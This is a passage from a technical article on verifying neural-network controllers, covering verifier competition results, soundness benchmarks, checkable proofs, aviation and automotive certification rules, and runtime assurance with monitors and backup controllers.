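| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classification, 4 elsewhere | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on sheared digits, 3 on ACAS Xu | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | Generated road scenes | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | 3,164 |

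The totals combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples. False proofs are more dangerous because they could lead engineers to deploy an unsafe network, whereas an invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time.

Agate's developer blames its errors on a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid, and has since fixed the bug. False proofs are a known risk of SobolBox's sampling method. Ladner and colleagues give no causes for the other tools' errors. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" in the 94 cases it got wrong, it would have come third instead of fourth.

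The "correct" column is less reliable than it looks. It includes 204 "proved" answers from SobolBox that no other tool refuted. PyRAT has no recorded errors, but its developers claim floating-point soundness only on ordinary processors, and it may have run on GPUs in the competition.

### Tests with known answers

If a quick search finds a counterexample to a false specification, the verifier stops before attempting a proof, and any bug in its bounds stays hidden. *SoundnessBench* (2024) therefore trains networks to give wrong answers at a few chosen points and correct, robust answers almost everywhere else. Standard searches miss these points, so the verifier has to attempt a proof, and any proof it reports is wrong.

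The original benchmark has 26 networks of several designs, with 206 planted counterexamples. It revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every specification in the 2025 competition version was false, so a developer who knew this could treat any "proved" answer as a bug. The 2026 version also contained true specifications. Five tools proved 14 of its 60 specifications, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, and the tool's only recorded error occurred on it.

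The SAT ReLU benchmark, proposed by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, uses logic puzzles. Each puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and a solution is a choice of true or false for each variable that satisfies every clause. The benchmark has 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, so the correct answers are known in advance.

ReLU networks can represent these puzzles exactly. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then

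ReLU(c − a − b)

is 1 when the clause above fails and 0 when it holds. The network also has to reject values between 0 and 1. For each variable x, it can do this with x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. A counterexample to the specification is then a solution to the puzzle.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, a tool from the University of Kent, answered all 100 correctly. CORA answered 99 correctly and got one wrong. These networks have only one hidden layer, so the test cannot reveal a bug in, for example, the way a tool bounds attention in a transformer.

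### A verifier written with an AI tool

Vibecheck came second overall and does not appear in the table of errors. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made mainly by instructing an AI model instead of writing the code by hand. They mostly used the model Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

The result shows that AI-written code can implement difficult verification methods well enough to compete with tools that research groups spent years developing. Vibecheck also passed the two benchmarks designed to expose mistakes, settling all of SAT ReLU and 53 of the 60 specifications in SoundnessBench.

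But Vibecheck's 3,108 correct answers with no recorded errors are weaker evidence than they seem. SuperSimple could find most counterexamples by search alone, so those cases hardly tested Vibecheck's proofs. SoundnessBench had 45 specifications with known counterexamples that this search missed. If those were a random sample of hard cases, finding no false proofs among them would still be compatible with an error rate of about 6%. For most other proofs, the main check was whether a rival tool found a counterexample. Agreement between tools helps, but tools that use similar methods can make the same mistake.

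None of this is unique to AI-written software. Experts have developed α,β-CROWN for years, and SoundnessBench still found bugs in it. A more reliable approach is to make every proof checkable, so that users don't have to trust the program that found it.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A counterexample is easy to check because it takes only one run of the network. To make a proof checkable too, the verifier has to record the cuts it made and why each final piece contains no counterexample.

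The two-neuron example needs one cut, at x = 0. On the left half, F is always 0.2. On the right half, the verifier used three facts:

F − 0.5x ≥ 0.2 (from the linear bound),

x ≥ 0 (from the cut),

−F ≥ 0 (if there were a counterexample).

Adding the first inequality, half of the second, and all of the third gives 0 ≥ 0.2, which is impossible. The certificate for this half of the box is the multipliers 1, 0.5 and 1. A checker only has to confirm that the linear bound is valid, that the two halves cover the box, and that the sum is right. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier because it doesn't have to find the cuts or the multipliers.

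Large proofs still need large certificates. For the six-variable planar drone, α,β-CROWN went through about 154 million boxes. Storing 12 four-byte limits for each would take about 7.4 gigabytes. If every cut halves a box, the verifier can record only which variable it cut, which would take less than 0.2 gigabytes at one byte per cut. The checker would then have to recalculate the bounds. Skipping the boxes that the verifier later cut would save at most half of that work. With exact arithmetic on an ordinary processor, the checker could easily take longer than the original 49 seconds. Storing the multipliers as well would reduce the computation but make the file larger.

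Isac and colleagues published *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* in 2022, and NeuralSAT's developers have since worked on generating and checking proofs. The competition does not yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal. Checking a proof would expose an error in the verifier's reasoning. But a proof about real numbers would still not cover the rounding in the deployed network.

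### Connecting the network to the rest of the program

Both the verifier and the checker also depend on a correct description of the network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX, the standard file format for networks, does not formally define its operations. Its documentation describes convolution in one sentence and refers readers to other software for details of some operations. Two programs can therefore interpret the same file differently. A working group is developing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

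The specification can also differ between tools. Training may use one definition of robustness and the verifier another, so a developer can train for a property that the verifier never checks. Cordeiro and colleagues propose writing the specification once, in a programming language, and translating it automatically for both training and verification.

They also describe an "embedding gap" between the quantities in a program and the numbers its network receives. Suppose a braking network takes distances of 0 to 60 metres, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the surrounding program divides by 50 instead of 60, a car 30 metres away appears to be 36 metres away. The proof about the network is still true, but the vehicle using the network brakes too late.

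Vehicle is a specification language intended to close this gap. A developer can state the requirement in terms of the problem, define how the program converts quantities into network inputs, and reuse these definitions. Vehicle checks that the data have the right dimensions before verification starts. It can also pass a proven property to the proof assistant Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs written by people.

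This division of work suits controllers because proof assistants are poorly suited to bounding a large network and most network verifiers cannot do induction. For the one-variable plant from the earlier sections, a verifier can prove that if the state is between −2 and 2, the next state is too. An engineer can then prove by induction in the proof assistant that every later state stays within these limits, and use that result in a proof about the whole program.

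CAISAR, a similar platform, works with more verifiers and can use several on one problem, but its types cannot specify the dimensions of the data. Cordeiro and colleagues, some of whom develop these two systems, describe programming-language support for verifying complete systems as a young field. Unless the verifier supplies a checkable proof, the proof assistant has to accept the property of the network without checking it. The proof can also leave out rounding. For example, a Vehicle specification given by Cordeiro and colleagues treats pixels as exact rational numbers, not floating-point values.

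## What do certification authorities ask for, and what protects a system where proof runs out?

A manufacturer that wants to put a neural controller in an airliner must convince an aviation authority that the whole aircraft is safe with it. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both accept mathematical proof as evidence for ordinary software. They are still working out what evidence they want for neural networks, and so far they have mostly dealt with networks that advise people.

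### Certifying conventional flight software

Authorities ask that failures capable of destroying a large airliner happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing can't demonstrate this. For 95% confidence, a fleet would have to fly about 3 billion hours without such a failure, which would take 10,000 aircraft a century at 3,000 hours a year each. Authorities therefore examine how the developers wrote and checked the software.

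The standard for this is DO-178C. It has five levels, which depend on the worst consequence a failure could have:

| Level | Worst consequence | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement and decision, and the separate effect of each condition |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage rule |
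| E | None | 0 | No coverage rule |

Developers start from written requirements and record which requirement each piece of code serves. They must justify or remove any line that serves none. Suppose the software must warn the pilot when the aircraft is below 500 feet and descending. A single line of code can do this, and three tests satisfy level A: low and descending, low and climbing, and high and descending. Only the first should produce a warning. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers also check how the software responds to equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

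DO-333, a supplement from 2011, lets developers replace some of these tests with formal proofs.

### Where a trained network does not fit

Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight helps meet. The code that runs the network doesn't show this either, because it only multiplies and adds and would be the same for any other network of that shape.

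Test coverage also stops being useful. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test can reach 100% coverage of a neural network. In the two-neuron example from the first section, with the constant changed to −0.1, a test at x = 0.8 runs every line of code, switches both neurons on and gives an acceptable output of 0.4, but the specification is false on more than half of the box.

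The requirements may have gaps too. If a network has to recognise runways, its training pictures largely determine what it will treat as a runway. If too few of them were taken in snow, a requirement is missing, and no coverage measure would reveal it.

In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) sees the central problem as showing that training has not introduced unintended behaviour. A verifier can rule out particular kinds of unintended behaviour, but only if somebody has specified them. Cofer and two colleagues used the verifier Marabou to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They found that the aircraft always turned away, as it should, from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

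### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a component has to work. For a network with a few sensor inputs, it can be a list of ranges, such as speeds from 100 to 600 feet per second. These ranges form a box, and a verifier can try to cover all of it. For a camera, the domain might be "daylight, dry runway, no fog", which nobody can translate into pixel values.

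Cofer, who works for the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, suggests two places to start. One is software at level D, which developers could test without examining how the network works. The other is simple networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs. He thinks these could reach level A if the developers justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. He expects complex networks, such as those that process images, to fall short of this for now.

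Aviation documents use some familiar terms differently. In Cofer's account, "stability" means that small changes around a training point do not cause large changes in the output. Earlier sections called this local robustness. Cofer uses "robustness" for behaviour on inputs near the edge of the operational design domain, and "generalisation" for behaviour on inputs inside the domain that lie between training points.

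Even a proof for the entire domain does not apply outside it, so the aircraft needs a way to detect when it has left the domain. Detecting that it has exceeded a speed limit is easy, but detecting unfamiliar lighting is much harder.

### What EASA and the FAA propose

EASA addresses the missing traceability through learning assurance. Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network generalises and is robust enough. They document the origin and quality of the data, test on independent data and give numerical bounds on how well the network generalises. They must also show that moving the network to the flight computer does not degrade its behaviour, which matters for quantised networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring formal methods as one acceptable way to meet such objectives.

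EASA has said it will initially accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and none at level A or B. This excludes policies trained by reinforcement learning and any controller whose failure could be catastrophic.

These objectives come from concept papers, which are guidance rather than law. EASA published its first proposed rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that the rules follow the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the rules to specific areas of aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the first proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. Comments closed in March 2026, but by September EASA had not responded to them or issued the second proposal. In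 June, a new concept paper extended the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, where a person may not be present.

The FAA is working from individual applications. In its 2024 roadmap, it favours starting with low-risk uses and with networks that don't change once in service. The roadmap doesn't prescribe detailed rules or a particular verification method. When existing methods don't fit a new technology, the FAA and the applicant agree on suitable evidence in a document called an issue paper.

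Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces a calculation that needs much more computing power, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its intended operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA approved the issue paper at level D without relaxing any requirements to accommodate a neural network.

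The FAA also wants evidence about characteristics of the finished network, including its expected error, the confidence in its output and its sensitivity to changes in its input. A verifier can bound the sensitivity, but the expected error depends on how often each input occurs, so it has to be estimated statistically.

### A joint standard, and the rules for cars

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to produce a standard that both authorities could accept. The standard, named ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, adds a development process for the trained network. This process fits between the existing standards for the whole system and those for software and hardware.

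The standard's first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. The committee opened a draft for comment in August 2025 and aims to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Kirov's *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a conference talk for 2026, still described the standard as under development. EUROCAE gave June 2027 as the target date for a companion report on reinforcement learning.

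Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, say the FAA is concerned that the standard concentrates on the development process rather than on evaluating the finished network. Formal verification could help with this, since a proof concerns the finished weights, however the developers arrived at them. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, connects formal verification to the standard's robustness requirements. Her example is a surrogate model, a network that imitates a slower calculation. For a recorded input x, the specification is

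l(x) ≤ f(z) ≤ u(x) for every z within 5% of x,

where l(x) and u(x) are the lowest and highest acceptable outputs. If the acceptable range is 90 to 110 and the verifier bounds the output between 93 and 108, the specification holds.

For road vehicles, the closest equivalent is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian. Manufacturers must present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from an AI component is acceptable. A formal proof can be part of that evidence, but the argument can also rest on other kinds.

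ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary, and manufacturers in the United States certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, without prior government approval. A learned driving system can therefore be on American roads without a regulator having examined the network or a proof about it.

### ForMuLA, a network that predicts wear

EASA and Collins tested what formal methods could contribute in the ForMuLA project (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance) and published their report in April 2023. Their test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment from sensor readings over time. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. The network isn't part of a control loop, so the proofs don't need equations of motion or a reachable set.

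Collins also turned the problem into a benchmark for the verification competition. Ladner and colleagues describe three convolutional networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. The benchmark pairs these networks with 41 specifications to make 62 verification problems. The specifications are of three kinds:

| Property | What may change | What the verifier must prove |
|---|---|---|
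| Robustness | 2 to 16 readings, by 5% to 40% | The estimate stays close to its original value |
| Monotonicity | Readings shift in one direction by 5% to 20% | The estimate does not move in the wrong direction |
| If-then | Readings vary within given ranges | The estimate lies in the expected range |

The if-then properties most resemble ordinary software requirements. An engineer might require that a bearing with very strong vibration never gets an estimate of more than 50 hours.

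Monotonicity requires that if stronger vibration indicates more wear, it never lengthens the estimated life. The verifier can compare f(x + s) with the known value f(x) for every permitted shift s around a recorded point x, so it doesn't need a second copy of the network. But this comparison doesn't prove that the estimate never rises as vibration increases. If f(x) is 100 hours, the network could output 80 hours after a 10% shift and 90 hours after a 20% shift. Both outputs pass because they are below 100, but the estimate rises between them.

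The proofs were also local. Engineers want the network to be stable and monotonic everywhere, but Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced each such requirement with a set of local properties at points from the test data. They checked these properties by bounding the network's output and searching for counterexamples in simulation. They report that the results confirm the approach is applicable, but leave for future work how well the local properties represent the global one. The proofs might not cover a bearing that wears in a way absent from the test data.

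EASA concluded that formal methods can help meet its objectives for stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks and more inputs. The project used statistical methods to check the quality of the data, which a proof about the network doesn't address. The network it studied has no influence on the flight. A learned controller would need all of this evidence as well as a proof about the closed loop.

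### How close are learned systems to approval?

Several learned cockpit systems have come close to certification, but their purpose is to inform pilots. Warwick, in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*, reported that the Swiss company Daedalean expected certification by early 2025 for PilotEye, which uses a neural network to detect objects in camera images. In CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager said that an AI-based traffic-detection system could receive certification early in 2026.

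None of the projects these regulators and companies describe puts a neural network in control of a certified aircraft, and developers have no agreed standard for a controller at level A or B. The alternative is to assume that the network may fail and to certify the system around it.

### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a monitor tracks the machine while a learned controller operates it. If the monitor predicts that the machine could leave its safe set, a simple backup controller takes over. Learned systems software can have a similar fallback, but a machine's monitor has to act early enough for the backup to prevent an accident.

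Consider the car from the section on barrier functions, which drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose a neural network drives and the backup simply brakes as hard as possible. Between the monitor's last "safe" result and the moment the brakes respond, the network might do the worst thing possible and accelerate, say at 3 metres per second squared. The monitor has to allow for this:

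| Delay | Braking available | Backup must take over at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 m/s² | 40 m |
| 0.1 s | 5 m/s² | 43.2 m |
| 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 56.6 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² (worn brakes) | 68.2 m |

In the third row, the car travels 10.4 metres during the delay, reaches 21.5 metres per second, and then needs another 46.2 metres to stop.

The general rule uses a set S of safe states that the backup can keep the machine within indefinitely. At each check, the monitor computes a set containing every state the machine could reach during the delay under any command the actuators allow. The network may continue only if this set lies inside S. Otherwise the backup takes over while the machine is still in S.

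This argument needs no proof about the network, which could have a billion weights or even keep learning in flight. The developers still have to prove the following:

- The backup never lets the machine leave S. A barrier function can show this, and a simple backup is usually much easier to analyse than a neural network.
- The monitor's enclosure contains the real motion, despite sensor errors, wind and mistakes in the plant's equations.
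- The delay never exceeds the assumed limit. It includes the time between two checks, the calculation, the switch itself and the response of the actuators.

The predictions cover only fractions of a second, so the enclosures grow little. But S still has to cover every state in which the network may operate, and a backup for a 12-variable drone has 12 variables too. An aircraft can't stop and wait as a car can, so its backup has to keep it flying safely until the pilot or another system takes over.

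The protection reduces performance. A network that brakes fully at 45 metres would stop the car with 5 metres to spare, but with a delay of half a second the backup would always override it at 56.6 metres. If software blocks the network from accelerating near the wall, the backup can wait until 50 metres. If a verifier proves that the network never accelerates there, the monitor can leave acceleration out of its prediction without restricting the network.

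The system also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If the network gets control back as soon as the monitor's condition holds again, the system may switch back and forth several times a second. Requiring a larger margin to return control than to take it away prevents this, but leaves the backup in control for longer.

Collins and Boeing demonstrated this arrangement with a test aircraft and a second aircraft acting as the intruder. According to Cofer, a neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a way to avoid the intruder. The monitoring software predicted the paths of both aircraft, assessed the two plans and selected one. The scenarios included different encounter angles, a moving storm cell and a network that the engineers had deliberately made defective. The defective network helped test the backup, which a good network might rarely have needed. Cofer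 gives no figures for how often the backup took over or how much it lengthened the route. The prediction depends on how the intruder behaves, so a sudden turn could make a plan unsafe after the software has selected it.

Runtime assurance might offer a route to certification for more critical functions. ARP4754, aviation's guidelines for complete systems, sometimes allows one of two independent parts to have a lower assurance level if the other meets the highest. A learned controller at level C could then work with a backup at level A. But EASA doesn't lower the level of a learned component merely because it belongs to a larger system, so the manufacturer would have to show that a single fault can't disable both the network and its protection.

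This can happen when a monitor shares sensors with the controller. The reflective surfaces that caused errors in the F1/10 racing car's lidar readings would also have affected a monitor using the same lidar, so the monitor could have let the car drive on.
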